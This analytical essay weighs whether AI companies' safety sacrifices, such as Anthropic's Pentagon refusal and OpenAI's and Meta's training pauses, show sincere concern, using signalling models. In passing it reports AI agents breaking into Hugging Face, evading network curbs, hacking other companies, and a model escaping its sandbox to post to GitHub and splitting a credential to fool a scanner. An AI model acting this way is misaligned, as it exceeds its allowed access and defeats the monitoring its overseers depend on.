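In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. It estimates the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Amodei says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic was the first leading developer to do this and is still the only one. He says the aim is to avoid helping China's military and intelligence services.

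Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million and refers to a single year, the company gave up sales equal to between 6.5% and 11% of that revenue. The same amount would be at most 3% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so the sacrifice looks much smaller now than it did when Anthropic made it.

Anthropic lost less profit than revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled firms, because it would have needed computing to serve them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, although much of that presumably went on training new models. If serving these firms had used up half of the income from them, losing $300 million in sales would have meant losing $150 million in profit. Anthropic lost even less if it could sell the same computing time to someone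 else.

Anthropic could also expect goodwill in Washington, where it was campaigning for tighter controls on the export of AI chips to China. It got little. It clashed with the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced it to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch. But its motive depends on what it expected in September 2025, when goodwill was a plausible return. A company on poor terms with the government may also have wanted that goodwill more than its rivals did, though outsiders cannot measure how much more.

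Another possible benefit is protection from Chinese competitors, who can use *distillation*, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Amodei says distillation is generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic. But in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, and a company with such a close Chinese rival has a commercial reason to keep its products away from Chinese developers.

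If rivals could have earned the same goodwill and chose to keep their Chinese-controlled customers, an insincere developer would probably have kept them too. The refusal is therefore evidence that Anthropic will lose money for something, though not necessarily for safety. An executive who wanted the United States to dominate AI but did not care whether the models were safe would have made the same decision. Amodei connects the two aims by arguing that democracies need a position of strength to negotiate safety agreements. For someone who rejects that argument, the refusal is evidence of patriotism but only weak evidence of concern for safety.

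### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI paused training after an accident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

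A second pause came in September. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent had slipped past network restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

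By then OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business conduct, had begun investigating the industry even before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If another attack led to a lawsuit, a judge would want to know what OpenAI had done after the first one. Continuing as before would have been hard to defend, so an insincere company would probably have paused too.

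When the Associated Press asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois mentioned the training pause. She said that the public wants to know that AI development is safe, "and that starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). A company might give this answer because it sincerely wants to reassure people by being careful, or because it only wants them to be reassured.

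Anthropic's conduct that summer suggests that the accidents mattered more than the companies' characters. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic has a much stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI, but the two companies reacted to similar trouble in similar ways.

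The breadth of the September pause is somewhat more informative about motive, because OpenAI could have done the minimum and stopped only the faulty training run. But its agents' intrusions into government websites had just become public, so even a purely self-interested company may have wanted to do more.

OpenAI probably gave up less than it seemed to by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that ignores the limits on its authority is dangerous, but it is also a poor product, because a bank or a hospital won't want to give it access to its systems. OpenAI also announced a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same time, so it still had something new to sell. By late October Mowshowitz was looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI gave up one version of its best model for a limited period. A developer that only pretended to care about safety would probably have shelved the model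 too if it had seen the same test results.

### Meta's delay

In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He offered the delay as an example while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. This gives Meta a private benefit, because a company that appears to restrain itself has a better argument against binding rules.

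Meta had also disclosed in August that Muse had hacked another company during a security test. It blamed a configuration error that gave the model internet access. After that incident, even a selfish company would have had good reasons to check its safeguards before a launch.

It is hard to estimate how much Meta gave up by the delay. Meta was behind its main rivals in April, when its Muse Spark model scored 52 on a composite index of AI ability and OpenAI's and Google's best models scored 57. It had no lead to lose, though it may have been in more of a hurry to catch up. It may also have welcomed a respectable reason to postpone the model if it wasn't yet good enough. The delay is weak evidence about Meta's motives unless we know how long it lasted and how ready the model was.

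### What a reputation for safety is worth

All these verdicts depend on how much a company gains from looking careful, and the stock market provided one measure of that gain. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, for its next system. Anthropic moved the start from November to January so that it could improve its security and the model's alignment. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors were rewarding the delay, an insincere developer would also have had a reason to announce one.

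The rise is poor evidence of that. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter by a critic of the company, points this out and declines to say how much of the rise the essay caused. Investors also already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month five weeks earlier in its S-1, the prospectus it published on 26 October. They may still have learned from the essay how Anthropic planned to present the delay and what laws it wanted.

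The prospectus is a better guide to what Anthropic expected when it made the decision. In it, the company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real losses for safety. Executives who expected investors to reward restraint would have had reason to boast about it in the prospectus. This evidence is limited, because companies fill the risk section of a prospectus with anything that might later provoke a lawsuit.

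The delay also had an ordinary commercial purpose. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it wanted better protection against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A thief who copied them would have Anthropic's most valuable product, so even a company insincere about safety would want to guard them. The delay also didn't stop Anthropic from selling anything it had ready. It released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, although it has since held back some newer models until their safeguards improve.

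Amodei calls the six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic also moved more than 100 extra technical staff to safety and security work, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. That is about 2% of its 5,300 employees, and outsiders may find the move easier to verify than an internal release date. The announcement also came at a useful time for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from safety campaigners who had once been its closest allies.

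The evidence on corporate customers is weaker. *Meet the Father of Claude*, a post from the investment firm Inter Capital, attributes Anthropic's popularity with banks, law firms, hospitals and defence companies partly to its published safety research and unusual governance, which it says these buyers examine before signing a contract. This is plausible but conjectural. The post puts Claude's share of corporate AI coding at 42% to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI, but market share doesn't show why customers chose a product. PitchBook attributes Anthropic's position to how deeply its coding tool is integrated into customers' systems.

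Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter suggests that model quality matters more to corporate buyers than a reputation for caution. Mowshowitz blames the data rule and a period when Anthropic's models were less impressive than its competitors'. Its reputation for caution had changed little since the previous quarter, although its admission in July that Claude had hacked three organisations may have damaged it. If buyers valued that reputation most, they should have been more patient with the less impressive models.

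The evidence on recruitment is only anecdotal. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September and publicly called for a pause in AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns. A company that wants to keep such people has a selfish reason to show restraint, but these resignations don't show how many engineers a pause would attract or retain.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, expects the largest gain to come from keeping competitors out. He told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" that would make them the safest choice for investors and chip suppliers. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Rolfes may be right about the effect, but this is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured how much that advantage would be worth.

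The table sets the costs and benefits side by side, with a verdict on each act.

| Act | Cost | Main private benefits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei; probably about two months of sales, with computers already in short supply | Publicity, grateful partners, less risk of liability | Modest evidence. An insincere rival would probably have restricted the model at first, but perhaps not for as long |
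| Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days | Some large corporate customers | Protection against misuse and copying | Modest evidence, because customers saw it as a defect |
| Anthropic's strict biological filters | Lost scientific customers, in unknown numbers | Less risk of a ruinous disaster | The best evidence here, if rivals really do choose looser filters |
| Anthropic refuses Chinese-controlled customers | Several hundred million dollars in revenue, and less in profit | Hoped-for goodwill in Washington, protection from copying | Good evidence that it will lose money for a cause, but weak evidence that the cause is safety |
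| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | At least two weeks of work on its latest models | Better standing with investigators and courts | Weak evidence. An insincere rival would probably have paused, though perhaps less broadly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | One version of its best model | Avoids selling an unreliable product, with GPT-6.1 Sol still on offer | Very weak evidence |
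| Meta delays Muse | Unknown | An argument against regulation, time to improve the model | Almost no evidence either way |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks, on a schedule that outsiders cannot check | Protection of its weights, better relations with critics, possibly a higher share price | Weak evidence |

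## Political costs: the Pentagon dispute and support for regulation

Refusing a government can cost a company far more than that government's business, because the government can also frighten off other customers. Anthropic took this risk in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

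### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out both uses. These restrictions caused no trouble at first, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

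Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.

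On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He would also cut it off from the department, its partners and every other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

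Amodei refused in public on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter of 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude in the department's own contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

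### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

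The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why this outcome differed from Lin's. Lin read the statute before her as requiring a malicious supplier, while two of the three Washington judges thought the one before them required only a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The third judge thought both laws required malice.

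One court defeat was enough to keep Anthropic's supply chain risk designation in force. Contractors that use Claude in federal work still face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

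### What Anthropic could expect to lose

Two days before the deadline, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) put the amount at stake at $200 million. Spread over two years, that is $100 million a year, or about 2% of the $4.6 billion Anthropic earned in 2025. If Anthropic had risked nothing else, refusing would have cost it little.

The threatened punishment made the Pentagon dispute expensive for Anthropic. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates that the company's executives gave the courts in March.

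| Business at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All public-sector business, if defence contractors cut ties | More than $500 million a year, which could shrink or disappear |
| All customers, allowing for how many would read the ban broadly | "Multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 |

Anthropic produced these numbers after the refusal, and it had a reason to make them large because it needed to show serious harm to win a quick injunction. But Hegseth had described the punishment to Amodei in person on 24 February, so the company could have made a similar estimate before it answered him.

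Suppose Anthropic saw a 50% chance of losing only its defence contracts ($150 million), a 35% chance of losing all its public-sector business ($500 million), and a 15% chance of a wider boycott costing $3 billion. The expected loss is then 75 + 175 + 450, or $700 million in revenue, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the boycott, the least likely outcome. If the chance of a boycott were only 5% and the chance of losing the public sector were 45%, the expected loss would fall to $450 million. The size of the sacrifice therefore depends mostly on how likely Anthropic thought a boycott was, which outsiders don't know.

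As with the Chinese-controlled customers, the loss in profit would have been smaller than the loss in revenue. But Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic was still a private company that depended on investors, so a boycott could have cost it more than the lost sales.

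### What followed

Business customers were mostly frightened. More than 100 asked Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with it. Negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions were disrupted, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. A partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales.

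Many consumers sided with Anthropic. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, as people angry at the Pentagon, or at OpenAI for signing with it, switched. The timing strongly suggests that the dispute helped. But the app was already climbing the rankings, and Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier and released a new model, Opus 4.6, that month.

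The refusal won sympathy among the people Anthropic wants to hire. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. However, the people who signed briefs did not necessarily apply for jobs at Anthropic, and the company was already growing so fast that the effect of extra applicants on its headcount would be hard to detect.

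Revenue is the least useful measure of the damage. Anthropic's sales more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, but most of its customers are businesses, many of which were buying coding tools. Lin had also lifted much of the threat within four weeks. Growth might have been faster without the dispute, because a lost contract doesn't show up in a total that is rising so quickly. The slower third quarter doesn't measure the damage either, since the Washington court upheld the designation only five days before the quarter ended. In October, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company still listed the dispute among the risks to its investors.

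### Was the benefit foreseen?

A company reveals its motive through the sacrifice it expected to make when it chose, so gaining new customers afterwards does not by itself cancel the signal. Similarly, someone who returns a lost wallet has shown honesty even if they receive an unexpected reward. But the new customers do give outsiders some reason to think the company expected them.

Suppose an outsider thinks Anthropic's executives were equally likely to have expected a gain of $200 million or $1 billion from the publicity, and for simplicity treats the expected $700 million loss as lost profit. An insincere developer would refuse only if it expected the larger gain. A sincere developer willing to give up $600 million for the two limits would refuse in either case. Refusal is therefore twice as likely from a sincere developer, so the refusal alone raises the probability of sincerity from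 50% to 67%.

Suppose that demand surges 80% of the time when executives expect the large gain and 30% of the time when they expect the small one. The chance of a refusal followed by a surge is then 0.55 for the sincere developer (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.3) and 0.4 for the insincere one (half of 0.8). The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, and the chance of sincerity falls to 58%. Without a surge, the ratio would have been 4.5 and the chance of sincerity 82%. The surge weakens the signal without cancelling it, and would not weaken it at all if executives had no way of predicting the surge.

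A sceptic can make a good case that Anthropic predicted the public's reaction. The dispute had been in the news since January, when Amodei published a long essay on the subject, and he discussed it with the *New York Times* on 12 February, so he had weeks to see how the public responded. A Pentagon memorandum accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, and Hegseth called its stance "corporate virtue-signaling".

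Signing would also have hurt Anthropic. It had recruited staff and won customers by promising to be careful, and some of them might have left if it had given in. Even an insincere company would have considered those losses. Anthropic also had reasons to think the threats were hollow. They contradicted each other, no government had ever applied the label to an American company, and as late as 4 March a Pentagon official wrote that the two sides were "very close". If Anthropic expected to lose little more than its defence contracts, protecting its reputation might have been reason enough to refuse.

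Private emails count against part of this case. In his emails with the Pentagon, which began on 4 December, Amodei defended the same two limits in polite and technical terms before the press took an interest, so he was not inventing a position for an audience. The emails don't show whether he would have held it after a threat of ruin if nobody had been watching.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI is the most useful comparison. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) notes that OpenAI made a new deal with the department after Anthropic's dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the deal on the evening of 27 February. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed all lawful uses, and its limits relied largely on existing law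 and policy. Amodei had refused partly because he thought existing law was inadequate.

In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. If OpenAI believed that the law and its own technical controls were enough, its decision to sign reflected a difference in judgement and is weak evidence about its sincerity.

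The agreement is more useful as evidence of what Anthropic could have done. An insincere company in its position could have accepted similar wording, kept the contract and announced that it had protected its principles, since few people would have studied the clauses. Anthropic turned down this option, which seemed to offer much of the praise for a much smaller sacrifice.

OpenAI's experience suggests that Anthropic may not have foreseen the admiration it received. OpenAI's executives had followed the same news, yet they didn't anticipate the anger at their own deal. They amended its surveillance terms within days, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The comparison is imperfect because Hegseth hadn't threatened OpenAI with a designation, and OpenAI's customers had never expected as much caution from it as Anthropic's customers did from Anthropic.

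This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will risk a large loss to keep a promise, but weaker evidence that safety was the reason. The weapons limit rested on the unreliability of current models, but the surveillance limit was about civil liberties. The limits also existed only in the contract, because Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests or change a model after delivering it. The department could buy similar services elsewhere, so the refusal prevented little harm directly. Anthropic may have thought the precedent was worth the loss, or its leaders may simply have been unwilling to sign.

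### Rules that also bind competitors

Anthropic's support for regulation has irritated the same administration. Amodei's leaked memo listed it among the reasons the Pentagon disfavoured the company. The best-known example is Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed three weeks later, in September 2025. The law's heaviest duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

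A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule burdens its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this in 1983 under the name *raising rivals' costs*. Suppose two companies sell the same service for $10, and a new rule adds $1 to the first company's cost per sale and $3 to the second's. If the second has to charge $13 to stay in business, the first can raise its price to nearly $13 and keep almost $2 more on every sale, even if its competitor stays in the market. Fixed costs also burden smaller companies more. A $10 million compliance programme would have taken 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 but a third of the revenue of a startup earning $30 million.

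Bruce Yandle, another economist, described the politics of such rules in the same year. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked these laws because they could sell illegally while the legal shops were closed. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI, comparing the bootleggers to chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. An outsider who knows only that a developer supports a safety rule can't tell whether it does so out of moral conviction, for profit, or both.

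In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that companies turn the rules meant to control them to their own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state legislation that he thought was damaging startups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer a single national standard.

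The exemption answers the charge about startups well, but not the narrower charge that the law burdens large competitors that had published less about their safety work. Anthropic had said that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, so complying would cost it little. But publishing a safety plan would cost Google or Meta little too, and a $1 million fine would hardly affect their prices. Neither raising rivals' costs nor sacrifice therefore explains Anthropic's support well. A likelier private benefit is that a mild law may reduce demand for a stricter one.

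Support for a rule would be stronger evidence of motive if the rule bound Anthropic more tightly than its competitors. SB 1047, a stricter 2024 California bill that would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, came closer to doing so. Anthropic was then much smaller than Google or Meta, so fixed compliance costs would have weighed on it more heavily. It asked legislators to remove the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic's conduct is only modest evidence of sincerity or insincerity, because a sincere company might have thought the original bill badly drafted and an insincere one would have wanted weaker enforcement. Its private lobbying, including over a federal bill whose draft leaked, is better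 evidence of which changes it wanted most.

Another test of motive is whether the position was unpopular. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and it had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that summer. This was a risk for a company with federal contracts. But most American voters favour regulating AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban, so Anthropic's position was popular even though it put the company at odds with the administration.

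Safety campaigners now accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture too. In November 2026, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement saying Anthropic had undercut its own safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Anthropic was telling investors that AI systems able to improve themselves were its competitive advantage.

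In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access, without waiting for its competitors, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Both motives could produce that condition, because a sincere company may fear handing the lead to someone more reckless, and an insincere one would welcome a slowdown of its rivals. Support for an enforceable limit on using AI to build better AI may be a harder test. The prospectus makes that work the core of the business plan and says Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. A limit would hurt Anthropic more than a competitor that depended on the work less, so an insincere developer in its place would have a strong reason to oppose one.

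## Costs borne when no one was expected to see

Anthropic refused the Pentagon publicly, so it could expect admirers as well as enemies. A company that thinks nobody will find out about a sacrifice can expect much less praise for it. If it puts the probability of discovery at *p*, its expected reputational benefit is *p* × *b*, where *b* is what the praise would be worth if everyone knew.

Suppose a safety measure costs 100 and the praise for it would be worth 120. A sincere developer also values the added safety at 60, while an insincere one values only the praise. In public, both would adopt the measure because the praise is worth more than the cost. In private, where the measure has a probability *p* of becoming known, the insincere developer adopts it only if 120*p* is more than 100, so *p* must be above 5/6. The sincere developer adopts it if 60 + 120*p* is more than 100, so *p* only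 has to be above 1/3.

| Chance of discovery | Sincere developer's expected gain | Insincere developer's expected gain | Who adopts the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −16 | −76 | Neither |
| 50% | +20 | −40 | Only the sincere one |
| 90% | +68 | +8 | Both |

When the chance of discovery is between 1/3 and 5/6, taking the measure reveals motive. Below 1/3, this sincere developer does nothing either, though one that valued the added safety at more than 100 would act even if it were certain that nobody would know. A sacrifice made in complete secrecy is therefore evidence of unusually strong concern, but a company that never makes one may still be sincere.

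Secrecy removes only the benefits that depend on others knowing about the measure. Suppose 30 of the 120 comes from avoiding accidents, which benefits the company whether or not anyone hears about the measure, and the other 90 comes from praise. The insincere developer now acts when *p* is above 7/9, and the sincere one when it is above 1/9. If avoiding accidents alone were worth more than 100, both would act even in total secrecy, and an outsider who later learned of the measure would learn nothing about their motives.

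### When the secret gets out

Outsiders don't know what chance of discovery, *p*, the developer expected. If an observer treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the sincere developer acts with probability 2/3 and the insincere one with probability 1/6. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing the developer act would raise a 50% chance of sincerity to 80%.

But she hears only about the acts that come to light, and these tend to be the ones that were likely to be discovered from the start. The probability that a developer acts and the act is discovered is 4/9 for the sincere developer and 11/72 for the insincere one. The ratio therefore falls to about 2.9, and the chance of sincerity to 74%.

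The same correction makes lapses stronger evidence of insincerity. The sincere developer skips the measure with probability 1/3 and the insincere one with probability 5/6, a ratio of 0.4. But the sincere developer skips it only when discovery is unlikely, so its lapses seldom surface. Among lapses that do surface, the ratio is 0.16, which lowers a 50% chance of sincerity to 14%. This assumes that both kinds of developer are equally good at hiding lapses. If insincere developers are better at it, a lapse that surfaces is weaker evidence of insincerity.

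### Burying a signal

People sometimes hide their good deeds. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) report that 17 anonymous gifts in the United States exceeded $10 million each in 2017. They devised a *signal-burying game* to explain why a donor might pay for a signal and then conceal it.

Senders in this game are of high, medium or low quality, and they want receivers to accept them as partners. Selective receivers accept only high-quality partners, while others also accept medium ones. A sender can send no signal, a clear signal that every receiver notices, or a buried signal that costs the same but that receivers notice only some of the time. A receiver who notices a buried signal can tell that the sender buried it. Signals are too costly for low-quality senders.

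In the simulations, half of the receivers are selective, receivers notice a buried signal a third of the time, and sending either a clear or a buried signal costs 1. A high-quality sender gains 12 from a selective partner and 3 from an undemanding one, while a medium sender gains 4 from either. If selective receivers accept only buried signals and undemanding ones accept both kinds, a clear signal brings the high-quality sender an average of 1.5 before the cost (half of 3), and a buried one brings 2.5 (a third of 7.5, the average gain across both kinds of partner). The medium sender gets 2 from a clear signal and 1.33 from a buried one. High-quality senders therefore bury their signals and medium senders send clear ones, so selective receivers are right to accept only buried signals.

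For an AI developer, the selective receivers might be safety researchers who discount anything in a press release. A company that keeps a sacrifice quiet gives up the wider public's approval but may earn the trust of the few people who find out. Hoffman and colleagues point out that gifts are never fully anonymous, because the recipient and the donor's friends usually know. Hiding a gift suggests that the donor doesn't care much about the crowd's opinion or expects the news to get out anyway, but it doesn't show that he is indifferent to his reputation. A company's engineers may also see a sacrifice that the public never hears about, and their loyalty is a private benefit too.

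Burying can also lose its meaning if everybody does it. Quillien (2019), in *Universal modesty in signal-burying games*, found that the game has another stable outcome, in which high and medium senders both bury their signals. Suppose 30% of senders are high-quality and 40% are medium, and receivers notice 80% of the high-quality senders' buried signals and 40% of the medium senders'. Out of every 100 senders, receivers notice 24 high-quality ones and 16 medium ones. A noticed signal therefore comes from a high-quality sender 60% of the time, though such senders are only 43% of those who send signals. The increase comes entirely from the difference in how often receivers notice the signals, since both groups bury them. If quiet restraint became the custom among AI developers, a discovered sacrifice would be evidence of sincerity only to the extent that sincere companies' sacrifices came to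 light more often than other companies' did.

### Who chooses what comes out

A hidden act can't serve as evidence until someone reveals it, and that person has usually chosen it from many others. Suppose two companies each made ten private decisions about safety last year, and the sincere company handled eight of them well while the insincere one handled four well.

Suppose a sincere company and an insincere one each made ten decisions, of which eight were good at the first and four at the second. If each company chooses one decision to publish, both will publish a good one, and readers won't be able to tell which company is sincere. If an outsider picks a decision at random, it is twice as likely to be good at the sincere company. If she picks two, they are 4.7 times as likely to both be good there. A hostile lawyer who looks for the worst decision will find a bad one at either company,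 so a single damaging document doesn't help tell them apart either.

The number of good decisions a company publishes can help show whether it is sincere. If an insincere company has made only four, it can't match a company that publishes five. If a hostile lawyer with full access found no bad decisions, that would also be excellent evidence of the company's sincerity.

| Source | Who selects | What is likely to be missing |
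|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure | The company | Warnings that managers ignored, and episodes that ended badly |
| Leak | An insider, and then a journalist | Ordinary good conduct, which isn't news |
| Court documents | Opposing lawyers, within limits set by a judge | Anything irrelevant to the legal claims |
| Former employees | People who left, often unhappily | The reasons of the managers they disagreed with |
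| Outside inspectors | The inspectors, if they can choose what to examine | Whatever the company manages to keep from them |

Inspectors who choose their own sample come closest to a random draw, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. Leakers and litigants are biased, but the records they release are usually better evidence than the company's own account, because the company could not withhold the embarrassing ones and few were written for the public. Outsiders can also allow for a bias if they know its direction. Evidence about a company is most credible when it runs against the source's bias, as when opponents report good news or friends report bad news.

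### OpenAI's internal pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed on 20 July that the company had paused its staff's access to a new model. The model, designed to work alone for long periods, kept trying when it met a restriction. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and also posted the results to the public site GitHub. In another case, it split a security credential in two so that a scanner would not recognise it.

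OpenAI built new tests from these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it, and then restored limited access. The model had been back in use for several weeks before the public heard about the pause.

That timing makes the pause more interesting than the ones OpenAI announced in August and September. It apparently came before the attack on Hugging Face, so senators weren't yet asking OpenAI about that breach. Few outsiders would have known if OpenAI had left the model running. Some of the story was already out, though, because other participants in the programming contest had seen the model's GitHub post and copied its method.

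Even so, an insincere company would probably have paused too. A model that evades its owner's security checks endangers the owner first, so OpenAI would have avoided that danger whether or not anybody was watching. The sacrifice was also limited, since only a small group was using the model.

OpenAI also chose when and how to tell the story. It told it after the repair had worked, and presented the episode as support for *iterative deployment*, its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from what goes wrong. Outsiders don't know whether its managers rejected other pauses that staff had requested. OpenAI did admit unflattering details, such as that its sandbox lasted only an hour and that the new monitor missed several minor incidents. This is some evidence of candour, but the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI will accept a net loss for safety.

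### Twenty per cent

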